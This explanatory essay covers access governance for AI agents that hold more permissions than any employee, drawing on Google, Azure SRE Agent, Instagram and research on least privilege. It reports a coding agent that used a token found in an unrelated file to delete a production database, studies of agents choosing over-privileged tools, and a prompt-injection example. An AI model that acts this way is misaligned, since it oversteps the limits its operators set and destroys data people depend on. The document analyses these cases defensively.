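# Governing AI automation that holds more access than any one person

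## How software came to hold more access than any employee

Companies that run large online services give some of their software more access than any employee has. The software deletes old records, replaces expiring keys and changes settings across thousands of customers' accounts, while an engineer may need a colleague's approval to look inside one. Companies accepted this because engineers had read the code beforehand and it did the same thing on each run. They now give some of the work to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step as the job runs. Many of the practices that keep such jobs safe, from second-person approval to emergency access, predate this change.

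### The vocabulary of access

Engineers call the live systems that real users depend on *production*, as opposed to test copies. Many production systems serve many customers from the same machines, and each customer's separate share is called a *tenant*. Microsoft's *Considerations for multitenant control planes* gives the example of a bookkeeping service where many firms keep their financial records, and each firm is a tenant. Customers worry about how well they are separated from one another. AWS's *Tenant isolation*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, describes mechanisms that block one tenant from reaching another's resources even when both share the same infrastructure.

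A *permission* allows one kind of operation, such as listing projects or deleting a file. Google Cloud is typical in that administrators grant permissions only in bundles, called *roles*. They grant a role to a person or a program on a particular resource, which can be a single item or a container that holds many. A role on a container covers everything inside it, so one grant at the top of the hierarchy can give a person or program access to a whole organisation's systems.

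Programs usually get their access through a *service account*, an identity with its own permissions that belongs to a program rather than a person. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, a program that signs in with a service account can reach everything the account can reach. The harm the program could do depends on the roles someone previously gave the account, and only loosely on the program's current task.

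### Jobs that cross every tenant

Most work in a shared system concerns one tenant at a time, as when a bookkeeper opens her firm's ledger or a support engineer looks into one complaint. Other work spans all the tenants, and Microsoft calls the part of a system that manages them together the *control plane*. It creates databases for new customers and stores each customer's configuration. It may also delete or archive old data in bulk and rotate credentials, replacing the keys and certificates that programs use to prove their identity. Fleet-wide configuration, such as changing one setting on every server that runs a given program, also belongs here.

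Microsoft estimates that a company with fewer than about five to ten tenants can do all this by hand. With more, the work takes up too much staff time, and small differences in how people do it start to cause faults. The company can't skip the work either. For example, disks fill up if a nightly clean-up stops running. Google went further in a 2016 book on how it runs its services, saying that past a certain volume, people cannot make production-wide changes manually at all. Well before that point, it said, having people oversee the process is a waste, because most changes are trivial or succeed after a simple restart and check.

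Software that must change something in every tenant needs, at some point, permission to make that change in each one. Microsoft warns that a control plane may hold the keys and secrets of all tenants, and that an attacker who gets into it might be able to access any tenant's data.

### How Google took its engineers' access away

Google also deliberately gave its engineers less access than its software, and it has described that choice in some detail.

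Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, used to administer machines over SSH, a tool for running commands on a remote computer. Most of those commands needed root, or unrestricted control of the machine, and engineers kept scripts for running them in their own home directories. As Google grew more concerned about patient, well-resourced attackers, it cut these privileges to the minimum and replaced SSH with small programs called Admin Servers. The Admin Server had permission to make changes, which engineers could only request. Changes to the Admin Server's own code required a code review, and the server logged who made each request, its parameters and its result. An engineer allowed to install a package on a machine could no longer use that access to read another program's logs there.

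Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, presented the general rule that Google built on this idea. Every change in production must come about in one of these ways:

- automation makes it, with no human involved;
- software checks it before it takes effect;
- someone makes it through an audited break-glass mechanism, which is emergency access that goes around normal authorization.

They had ordinary accidents in mind. An engineer means to shut down a service in an idle cluster but types the name of a busy one. Another writes a quick, unreviewed script to delete old data, gets a wildcard wrong, and wipes other data on every machine at once. They also considered insiders who do such damage on purpose and outsiders who have stolen an insider's password.

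The argument for removing people rested partly on arithmetic. A healthy on-call rotation needs about 14 engineers, so 100 services need about 1,400. Suppose each engineer has a 0.1% chance of accidentally causing a major outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then 1 − 0.999¹⁴, or about 1.4%, for a single team, and 1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 75%, for all of them. The 0.1% is illustrative, and the formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Whatever the exact rate, the risk grows with the number of people who hold dangerous access, even if each of them is trained a little better.

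Czapiński and Wolafka classified a sample of Google's outage reports and extrapolated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages in scope, a figure Google repeated in a 2020 book on secure systems. This is Google's estimate of its own programme, and it leaves most outages unaffected. Still, they judged the savings to be well above the cost of adoption. They conceded that automation makes mistakes, but argued that engineers have to fix a fault in automation only once, whereas people constantly join and leave a team and each newcomer can repeat an old error.

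Google calls the controls that remove human access "No Persons", or NoPe. Google Cloud's *How Google protects its production services* describes them as of June 2024. Programs at Google run on Borg, a system that distributes work across the company's machines, under identities called production roles. Before No Persons, a member of such a role could read, write or delete all the data the role owned and run code with its authority. Under No Persons, an engineer is at most *eligible* for membership. To become a member, the engineer must give a business reason and get approval from another authorized person (multi-party authorization), and the membership then expires, typically in less than a day. For most purposes, engineers do not get even temporary membership and instead send their commands through safe proxies, tools that run only a defined set of commands.

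The strictest settings cover what Google calls foundational services, such as the systems that manage identity and access for everything else. Even emergency access to these services needs a second person. The one exception is when Google has locked itself out of its own systems. It stores the keys for that case offline on tamper-resistant hardware and records the complete session whenever someone uses them. Not every Google service has reached this level, and the company says some need more time.

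*How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely* (Beekley and Bird, 2022) describes how this works for one team that runs security services. Nobody on the team has standing access to production that they can use alone. The team prefers full automation, then a tool that guides a person through the change, then a single command that a colleague has approved, and only then break-glass emergency access. After the team began to enforce this order as policy, its use of colleague-approved manual commands fell by half compared with the year before. It still rotates a few unusual credentials by hand because automating the task would save only a couple of hours a year. It also keeps some manual commands because nobody can foresee everything an incident will require.

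### The bargain with reviewed code

Removing people's access achieves little if any of them can write a program and run it under an identity that still has that access. Google addresses this with Binary Authorization for Borg, which checks whether a program is allowed to run under a given identity.

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the path that code must normally take. An engineer writes a change, and at least one other engineer reviews and approves it. An isolated build system turns the source code into a runnable program and signs a certificate recording which sources it used. When someone submits the program as a job, Borg's central controller checks it against the policy of the service identity it will run under. The controller issues the cryptographic credentials the job needs to reach data only if the job passes. The check applies even when the person submitting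 the job is authorized to do so. It covers configuration as well as code, so nobody can change a command-line setting without review. Another process checks at least once a day that running jobs still comply. In an emergency, a developer can override the block, and the system then notifies the central security team and the team that owns the identity.

Together, No Persons and Binary Authorization for Borg moved direct access from people to code that someone other than its author had reviewed. Requiring review was useful because the code was predictable. A reviewer who reads "delete records older than seven years" knows what the program will do when it runs, barring bugs.

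Bugs in such automation can do great damage. Google describes a multi-petabyte storage cluster on which engineers had left the first disk of each machine unused to improve speed. A year later, some automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine held no data and was safe to wipe. It erased the whole cluster at once, and the data survived only because there were live copies elsewhere. Predictable behaviour is not necessarily safe, but the faulty rule was in the code, where an engineer could find it, see why it had fired and remove it for good.

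### When a model chooses the steps

AI agents handle incidents and odd cases that ordinary automation was not scripted for. *AI in SRE*, a white paper on Google's practice by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes an agent named AI Operator that responds first to production alerts. It investigates the cause and selects a remedy. For minor incidents the agent carries out the remedy alone, but for critical operations a human engineer must accept it first. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. AWS made a comparable product, DevOps Agent, generally available on March 31, 2026 (AWS, 2026). The product, now called AWS Ops Agent, also lets customers build their own agents to automate recurring work.

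A check like Binary Authorization for Borg can confirm that engineers reviewed the program that calls an AI agent's model and the configuration that sets the agent's instructions and tools. But engineers cannot review the agent's actions in advance, because the model produces them during the run, based on what it finds in the systems it is working on.

Ordinary programs also choose between actions based on data, and code review doesn't always catch the bad outcomes. The automation that wiped the storage cluster branched on what it found on the disks, and no reviewer had foreseen the result. But a reviewer of ordinary code can read the condition on which it branches, and the same data will lead to the same branch tomorrow. Neither is generally true of a language model. In *AI in SRE*, a 2026 blog post that accompanies the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser acknowledge that Google's AI-based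 systems are "not always deterministic".

To measure how much agents vary from run to run, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave agents the same task several times. They compared whether the agent succeeded each time and whether it took the same actions in the same order. To compare order, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then divided by the length of the longer list. An agent can score well on success but badly on this measure, and the researchers note that varying action sequences make compliance audits harder. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in overall reliability. The tests used benchmark tasks rather than live operations, and stronger models have come out since, but the finding weakens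 the case for expecting agents to become predictable simply by becoming more capable.

The uncertainty is already there when someone sets the agent's permissions. Least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs, assumes that somebody can say what the task needs. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, put an open question to the public about how to apply the rule when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". An administrator who has to set permissions today will be tempted to grant more access than the job turns out to use, because an agent that lacks a permission partway through a job stops.

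Many jobs are better done without an agent. Malesevic and Heiser list among Google's principles that operations do not need replacing if classic automation already handles them well or easily could. That leaves jobs irregular enough to make a fixed script awkward, some of which reach across thousands of tenants.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it. A company serves 10,000 tenants from one shared system. No employee may open more than one tenant at a time. The company tells an AI agent to remove an obsolete add-on from the 2,000 tenants that still have it.

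The rule for employees is a simplified version of real ones. At Google Cloud, for instance, staff have no access to customer data by default, and those who need it must give a valid reason and get another person's approval for temporary access. An employee at the invented company could in principle do the removal one tenant at a time. At ten minutes each, 2,000 tenants would take 333 hours, or about eight working weeks.

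A conventional script would remove the add-on in an afternoon. It might check each tenant for the add-on, confirm that nobody had used it for a year, and delete a fixed list of files and settings. Two engineers could read the script beforehand and debate whether a year is long enough. But no fixed list would fit every tenant if customers had renamed the add-on's tables or linked them to other records, so the company chose an agent, which examines each tenant and works out what belongs to the add-on there. If the agent mistakes a table of old invoices for a leftover in the 1,400th tenant and deletes it, no reviewer could have caught the mistake beforehand, because the agent decided what to delete only after the job began.

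## What it means to exceed every person's permissions

The agent in the invented case can delete tables in 2,000 tenants, while no employee may open more than one tenant at a time. A permission here means one operation on one resource, such as deleting tables in tenant 1,400. A is the set of permissions the agent holds during the job, and P(h) is the set that a person h holds at any one moment. The agent exceeds every person's permissions if no one person holds all the permissions in A at once, that is, if A ⊈ P(h) for every h.

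The definition compares the agent with each person separately, and the number of permissions doesn't matter. An agent with three permissions exceeds an engineer with three thousand if she lacks one of the agent's three.

### Pooled permissions and permissions nobody has

An agent can exceed every person's permissions even when someone already holds each permission it has. Suppose one clerk may enter payments and another may approve them, a split that companies use so that no clerk can pay himself. An agent with both permissions exceeds each clerk's permissions. Its set A lies inside the union of all the sets P(h) but not inside any single one. By giving both permissions to one agent, the company has removed the separation between entering and approving payments.

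An agent can also hold a permission that no person has. Google's No Persons controls create this situation deliberately. A company that does this may have nobody who does the same work by hand and would recognise from experience that the agent is doing it badly.

The agent in the invented job could be pooling employees' permissions or holding some that no employee has. If 2,000 employees each opened a different tenant, together they would hold everything the agent holds, and the agent would only be pooling their permissions. If only 300 employees have this kind of access, they can cover 300 tenants at once, and no employee holds the agent's permissions in the other 1,700 at that moment. Yet any one of those employees could work through all 2,000 tenants in eight weeks. The definition therefore has to count only the permissions a person holds now, not those she could obtain over time. Otherwise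 the one-tenant rule, which limits how much an employee can damage at once, would make no difference to the comparison.

### The same permission at a different speed

Suppose the company appoints an administrator who may open every tenant, and gives the agent exactly her permissions. A equals P(h), so by the definition the agent does not exceed her permissions. If she deletes invoices at ten minutes per tenant, she gets through six tenants in an hour. At the same pace, 1,000 copies of the agent would get through all 2,000 tenants in 20 minutes. A customer who notices missing invoices an hour after the first deletion would catch the administrator at her sixth tenant, but the agents would have finished 40 minutes earlier.

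The definition misses this difference because a permission set records whether someone may do something, but not how often. One fix is to attach a rate to each permission. The agent would then also exceed a person if it could use a shared permission faster than that person can. Companies rarely had to write such limits for staff, because people work slowly anyway, but some research systems now set them for agents. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe one such system, ToolFence, which checks whether an agent's calls stay within an assigned budget.

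The definition also includes harmless cases. A backup program exceeds every person's permissions if only it may write to its own log file. Exceeding everyone's permissions means that the company can't limit the agent simply by holding it to what some employee may do, but it doesn't prove that the agent is dangerous.

### On-behalf-of access, superusers and confused deputies

With on-behalf-of access, an agent handles each person's request using that person's permissions, so it cannot exceed them. For example, Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog page describes a debugging assistant that Microsoft previewed in November 2026 for developers who run apps on its cloud. The assistant works under the developer's identity, sees only what the developer may see, and makes no changes.

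A human superuser is a person whose permissions cover the whole system. If a company has one, none of its agents exceeds every person's permissions. A company could technically remove the problem by giving one manager every permission, but this would make it less safe, because anyone who stole the manager's password would control everything. But a working superuser can herself inspect any tenant the agent has changed, which is an advantage.

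A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its high privileges for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using the example of a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and when one named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it could not detect that it was using its own authority to carry out a user's request.

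A confused deputy only needs more permissions than the person making the request, and many colleagues may hold the same permissions as the deputy. An agent with more permissions than any one person can also do harm without being tricked. In the invented case, the agent follows a legitimate instruction from its own company and deletes the invoices through its own misjudgement.

Meta's Instagram support chatbot was a confused deputy on a large scale. It helped people who were locked out of their accounts and could send them password resets. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports that attackers asked the chatbot to use their own email addresses, and it complied. They could then set a new password and take over any account without two-factor authentication.

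Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, states that the tool "worked properly" and that the fault was a bug in a separate code path, which failed to check that the address matched the one on file. This fits Whittaker's account, since the chatbot could have passed on a request that other code should have refused. Meta has an interest in describing the fault this way. If the description is right, the remedy is an ordinary check in code outside the chatbot, which Meta promises to fix before it relaunches the tool.

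The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) give April 17 as the date of the breach and May 31 as the date Meta discovered it, more than six weeks later. They put the number of people affected at 20,225. That number may be too high, although Whittaker treats it as a minimum. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta calls its count of 37 users there an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords.

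### The intersection rule

Under the intersection rule, an agent may do only what both its user and its own settings allow. Write S(g) for what the settings of agent g allow. When g works for user u, the rule is:

Allowed(u, g) = P(u) ∩ S(g)

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between two sets. The overlap can't include anything missing from P(u), so the agent can never have a permission that its user lacks.

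The rule is a good defence against confused deputies. A stranger has no permissions over someone else's Instagram account, so the overlap is empty and the agent can do nothing to it. But the rule works only if the system knows who the user is. People who have lost access to an account can't sign in to prove their identity, and at Meta the comparison of email addresses should have established it.

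The same rule blocks the hypothetical job. Suppose the employee who gives the instruction has tenant 1 open. Her permissions cover only that tenant, while the agent's settings cover 2,000, so the rule allows the removal in tenant 1 and forbids the other 1,999. She could open the tenants one at a time and have the agent work in each, but even at a minute per tenant this would take her 33 hours and leave no time to check what the agent did.

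The rule rests on a short argument:

1. An agent acts for a person.
2. Nobody can pass on authority they lack.
3. Therefore no agent may have more authority than the person it acts for.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which people seldom state: that the agent gets all of its authority from that one person.

When a developer asks a coding assistant to repair a test, the assistant is plainly acting for a person. This is less clear for a clean-up that runs every night. Nobody requests each run, and the engineer who scheduled it did so for her employer and may have left the company years ago. The organisation is the more natural *principal*, the party for whom an agent acts. The invented company runs the system that its 2,000 tenants share. Within what its customers have agreed to, it has authority over every tenant and can delegate that authority.

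This reply makes the job legitimate, but the intersection rule then restricts very little. If u is the whole company, P(u) contains almost everything, so its overlap with S(g) is just S(g), and the agent's own settings are the only limit. Someone must also be entitled to speak for the company. An employee who types "remove the add-on" does not act with all of her employer's authority.

Zhou and Zhang give the organisation a smaller role. They define a task grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority, which organisational policy can limit. Under that definition, the organisation adds no authority of its own, so the invented job still has no legitimate source of authority.

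The authority to do something is separate from the authority to appoint someone to do it, and the claim that nobody can pass on authority they lack confuses the two. A hospital board can appoint a surgeon even if none of its members may operate. Cloud systems also separate the two. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, which covers its operations agent Azure SRE Agent, explains that owning a subscription does not give someone the right to approve the agent's actions. Yet the portal lets an owner who has no role on the agent become its administrator. Because such owners can give themselves the permission, they effectively have it already, which is consistent with the claim. This defense fails where a company requires a second person to confirm each grant, because nobody can then take the permission alone.

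People can also hold authority jointly, as when a cheque needs two signatures. Google's foundational services require a second person even for emergency access, so two engineers together can do what neither may do alone. If two people can use such authority, it is hard to see why they could not also delegate it. They could set up an agent with more access than either has alone, without granting anything the pair lacked. The argument shows that an agent's authority must come from someone entitled to give it, but not that it must come from one person, or that the person giving it must hold every permission the agent gets.

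In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026), researchers at Huawei, take the stricter view that agents "must function only with a user delegation", and they built an access-control design around that requirement. Under their design, an agent may open a folder only if a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a human who may open the folder, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation to which the folder belongs.

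The benefit of limiting an agent to the access delegated to it is clearest against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. In one example, Alice delegates work to a planning agent, which gives a second agent permission to read a design document. The document contains a planted instruction to push the project's code to production. The second agent may be fooled, but it can't push the code because nobody has given it access to the repository.

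The design checks permissions quickly enough that speed is not a serious objection. In tests on synthetic data with up to about 786,000 stored relationships, the median check took less than seven milliseconds. A minority of slow checks roughly doubled the average time in the larger tests.

Ibrahim and Li prove that for each permission an agent has on an object, some human holds the same permission and has delegated it, directly or through other agents. The agent therefore cannot have a permission that nobody holds, but it can combine permissions from different people. If Alice delegates her access to tenant 1 and Bob delegates his to tenant 2, an agent whose session covers both can work in both, which neither Alice nor Bob can do. The design can require several people to approve a delegation, but at least one human must hold the permission individually, so authority that exists only when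 two people act together cannot be delegated. A company that adopted this design could end up with an agent that has more access than any employee, while a job that two managers had properly authorised together might be impossible.

### How Azure SRE Agent borrows permissions

Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in a customer's cloud systems and can repair them. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credits them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. The product combines the agent's permissions with a person's, but differently than the intersection rule does.

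According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, each agent has its own *managed identity*, which is Azure's form of service account. Whoever creates the agent chooses which groups of resources it covers and whether it may only read them or also change them. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* sets out what happens when the agent then tries to run a command:

1. The agent tries the command under its own identity.
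2. If Azure refuses because the identity lacks permission, the agent explains this and asks to use a person's credentials.
3. A user with the SRE Agent Administrator role can press a button marked "Grant permissions". For standard users the button is disabled.
4. The agent runs the command again with the administrator's permissions. If the administrator lacks the permission too, the command fails.
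5. The result names the administrator who gave access.

The same sequence applies to scheduled runs and autonomous work. An agent with read-only permissions that responds to an incident at night must find an administrator before it can repair anything.

The intersection rule would allow an agent only the permissions that its own identity and the consenting administrator both hold. Azure SRE Agent can use permissions that either holds, provided the administrator agrees to the borrowing. Each command runs under one identity, but a task may consist of many commands. The agent could read logs that the administrator cannot see, then use the administrator's permissions to restart a server that its own identity cannot touch. Over the whole task, it would use more access than either its own identity or the administrator has. This still pools their permissions, but the administrator's consent makes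 it more defensible than pooling them silently.

The scope of one consent is not entirely clear. *Agent Permissions* explains that in a deep investigation the agent reuses the administrator's access token, a temporary digital credential, for every operation in that task. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, another page on the same product, states that the agent does not retain the administrator's permissions after the operation ends. If the token lasts for the whole investigation, an administrator who approves one command may also be allowing later ones that the agent has not yet chosen.

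A separate setting controls whether the agent needs approval before using permissions it already has. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two options. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it acts and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production. It also suggests watching the agent for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous for the kinds of request that administrators always approve. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can still send emails or post messages without approval unless someone adds a separate rule.

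These settings matter most for users who have fewer permissions than the agent. A Standard User may request an action but may not approve it. In Review mode, an administrator must approve the action, which keeps such a user from freely using the agent's greater permissions. Autonomous mode has no such safeguard, and the main limit is what the agent's identity can do. Standard Users may also create and edit scheduled tasks. When they create one through the API, they cannot choose a more autonomous mode than the agent's general setting, but Microsoft notes that this restriction applies only at creation. A Standard User could apparently rewrite a task that an administrator had set to run autonomously, and the agent would carry out the new instructions without anyone's approval.

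*How to Connect Azure SRE Agent to Azure MCP* (dbandaru, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, warns of a closely related risk when the agent is given more tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. People with access to the agent "effectively inherit the permissions of the agent's managed identity". The post suggests separate agents, with separate identities, for different groups of users.

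Azure SRE Agent also has limits that no permission can remove. It rejects every delete command and every command for Key Vault, Azure's service for storing secrets. If the deletions in the invented job had to go through Azure's command line, the agent would reject all of them, even with an administrator's consent.

### Why permission lists understate power

Azure SRE Agent can run a command that creates a role assignment, which gives a person or program new permissions, if the agent's identity allows it. The command is one entry among many in a list, but an agent that has it can grant access to systems that it can't access itself.

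Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, calls this kind of power *gatekeeping*. An agent may have no access to sensitive data and yet decide whether somebody else gets it. Parisel's second reason why permission lists mislead is *composition*, meaning that an agent can have effects through other agents it influences. If agent U writes to a queue and agent V acts on what it reads there, U may be able to cause actions that only V has permission to take, and someone who reviews the two agents' lists separately will not see this.

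Parisel's remedy is to work out each agent's *effective autonomy*, which is its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of others. For U to influence V, the two must be able to exchange messages, or U must be able to write to something that V reads. The link must also be important enough to meet a threshold the company chooses. Parisel scores importance by how far apart in the organisation the two agents' actions lie, using the pair of actions that are farthest apart. The score starts at 1/2 for two resources that have only the top of the company in common and is divided by four for each further level they share. A multiplier between 1 and 2 raises the score for sensitive resources.

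In Parisel's worked example, a finance agent can write to a company's wire transfers and to a queue of signing requests. An engineering agent reads that queue and a software release manifest. Finance and engineering share one level below the top, so the link between the two agents scores 1/8 × 1.75, or about 0.22. That just meets the threshold, so the finance agent's effective autonomy grows to include reading the manifest. A link between two agents whose relevant actions all fall within one finance division scores about 0.014, which is too low to count.

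A system satisfies *least autonomy* if it meets three conditions. No agent's effective autonomy may spread across the organisation beyond a set budget. Someone must have authorised each link of influence. Linked agents may not combine an approval with the access it unlocks, or combine areas that policy keeps apart.

Parisel offers the method as a conservative screen. When a link shows that U might affect V, the method treats U as able to command all of V's actions. This overstates U's power when V checks what it receives. The worked example is constructed, so it can't show how many false alarms the method would raise in a real company. Still, overestimating power seems better than underestimating it when the purpose is to choose which arrangements a person should review.

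The definition of exceeding every person can use effective autonomy instead of the plain permission set A, as long as it does so for both people and agents. A head of finance may have no access to the payment system but still get payments made by asking a clerk. Comparing an agent's indirect power with only her direct permissions would exaggerate the difference.

Parisel's score also leaves out the most striking feature of the invented job, the number of tenants it can reach. The score takes the widest distance between any two actions and does not count how many actions there are. Tenants in a shared system usually sit side by side at the same level. If they are equally sensitive, an agent that can delete tables in two of them gets the same score as one that can delete tables in 2,000. Parisel calls the score a "blast radius", but engineers generally use that phrase for the number of systems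 or tenants that one run of a job can change. A company that wanted to describe the agent's power over its customers would have to record that number separately, along with how quickly the agent could act on them all.

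## Service accounts when a model decides what to do

Companies often connect an AI agent to their systems as they would any other program, through a service account. Suppose the invented company runs its nightly clean-up under an account called *cleanup*. Each operation goes through these steps:

1. The program presents a *credential*, such as a secret key or a temporary token, to prove that it may act as *cleanup*.
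2. The system looks up the roles that administrators have given *cleanup* and checks whether they allow the operation, for example deleting a file in tenant 12.
3. If they do, the system deletes the file and logs the account, the operation and the time.

A copied service account credential works as well as the original. If a service account named *cleanup* deletes a file, the log records which account deleted it, but not why. That record was usually enough with conventional software, because an engineer could trace the account to the program that used it and find the line of code that made the request.

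### Why companies tolerated wide permissions

Most accounts are allowed to do far more than they ever do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a Microsoft analysis in which people and programs used only 1% of their cloud permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that build and test software automatically. The study found that 99.8% of the workflows had more permissions than they needed.

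Companies could tolerate excess permissions because fixed code didn't use them. A clean-up script with permission to delete every database still deletes only old records if its code contains no other delete command. Barring a bug, someone could use the remaining permissions only by stealing the credential or changing the code, and controls such as Binary Authorization for Borg made unreviewed changes hard. Trimming permissions also took work, and removing too many would break the job.

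An agent may use any permission that seems to help with its task, including ones that a script would have left unused for years. If it can read files and run commands, it may also find credentials that nobody meant it to have. A script typically stops when the system refuses a request, but an agent may look for another way to complete the task. Anyone who later traces an action through the log will reach a model whose choice depended on what it had read during that run.

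*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that four parties may now be involved in one request: the user who set the task, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call. A valid credential is therefore weak evidence that anyone authorised the particular action. The paper concludes that systems should check each call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting a broad credential issued at the start.

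### How agents get their identities today

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports on an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry association, ran in January 2026. It drew 228 responses from IT and security professionals. When the survey asked how an agent's identity is typically represented when it acts, they answered:

- an application or workload identity, meaning one that belongs to a program: 52%
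- a shared or generic service account: 43%
- a dedicated identity for the agent: 36%
- a human user's identity: 31%
- unsure: 12%

The figures add up to 174% because respondents could give more than one answer. They are percentages of organisations, not agents, so they don't support Baron's heading that "Most AI Agents Do Not Operate as Distinct Identities". An organisation with fifty agents on dedicated identities and one on a shared account would be counted under both answers.

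Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, commissioned and paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. In the alliance's press release, Aembit's chief executive uses the results to argue that existing access tools weren't designed for agents. Aembit's involvement is a reason for caution, particularly about the opinion questions. For example, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, but only 21% agreed strongly.

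A third of respondents did not know how often their organisation replaces its agents' credentials, and another 9% said rarely or never. Of those who could estimate how long it takes to set up and maintain authentication for a typical agent, about 40% said four days or more. That much work gives teams a reason to reuse an existing account. But a shared account has the permissions of every job that uses it, so an agent that shares one with the billing system can also issue refunds. Sharing an account also makes it harder to tell who or what took an action, which is a record-keeping problem.

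### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The main account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, posted on X the next day.

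The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation on Railway's programming interface, or API, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the production database was deleted within nine seconds.

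The deletion also erased the backups that Crane could see, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The latest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

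Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's April 27 announcement that the data had been recovered and describes the restoration as apparently complete. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site backups in case of disaster. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

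Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules for the agent, but neither stopped the deletion. Crane argues that rules in a prompt can only advise a model, so the systems it calls have to enforce them. He says he would never have stored the token if he had known what it allowed.

Abdelwahab attributes the deletion to an agent that misjudged its task and a token with the widest possible scope. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the narrower scopes obvious, and that customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from the dashboard, while one made through the API took effect at once. Railway has since given the API the same delay. Some outsiders put more of the blame on PocketOS. One reply in *Any changes to protect database backups from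 volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum opened on Railway's forum, suggests that anyone who doesn't keep a production key "in a random file" should be fine. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system and had not checked. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. A model generates its explanation after the action, and the explanation may not match what led to it. But Railway independently confirms that the agent found a token on the machine and used it to delete a production volume.

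Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and customers can limit a project token to one environment, such as testing. Crane therefore seems to be wrong about environments, but none of these tokens is limited to particular operations. If Crane needed a token to change domains in production, even one limited to that environment could apparently have deleted the production volume too.

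The token came from a PocketOS account and let the agent do only what the token's owner could already do, so this was not a case of an agent with more access than any one person. A review of the permissions assigned to the agent would not have revealed the danger, because in practice an agent also has the permissions of every credential it can find.

### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

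When the agent at PocketOS met an obstacle, it turned to more powerful access. Experiments suggest that this is common. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete it. In one task, the agent must record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the ordinary personnel system, which validates the change and notifies people, or write directly to the employee database, which skips both steps. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. Six of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of tasks.

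In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and counted how often each model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 1.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 38.4% for Qwen3.5-397B and 63.4% for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they removed temporary errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B used a powerful tool in only 6.1% of tasks, so it had mostly chosen powerful tools in reaction to those errors.

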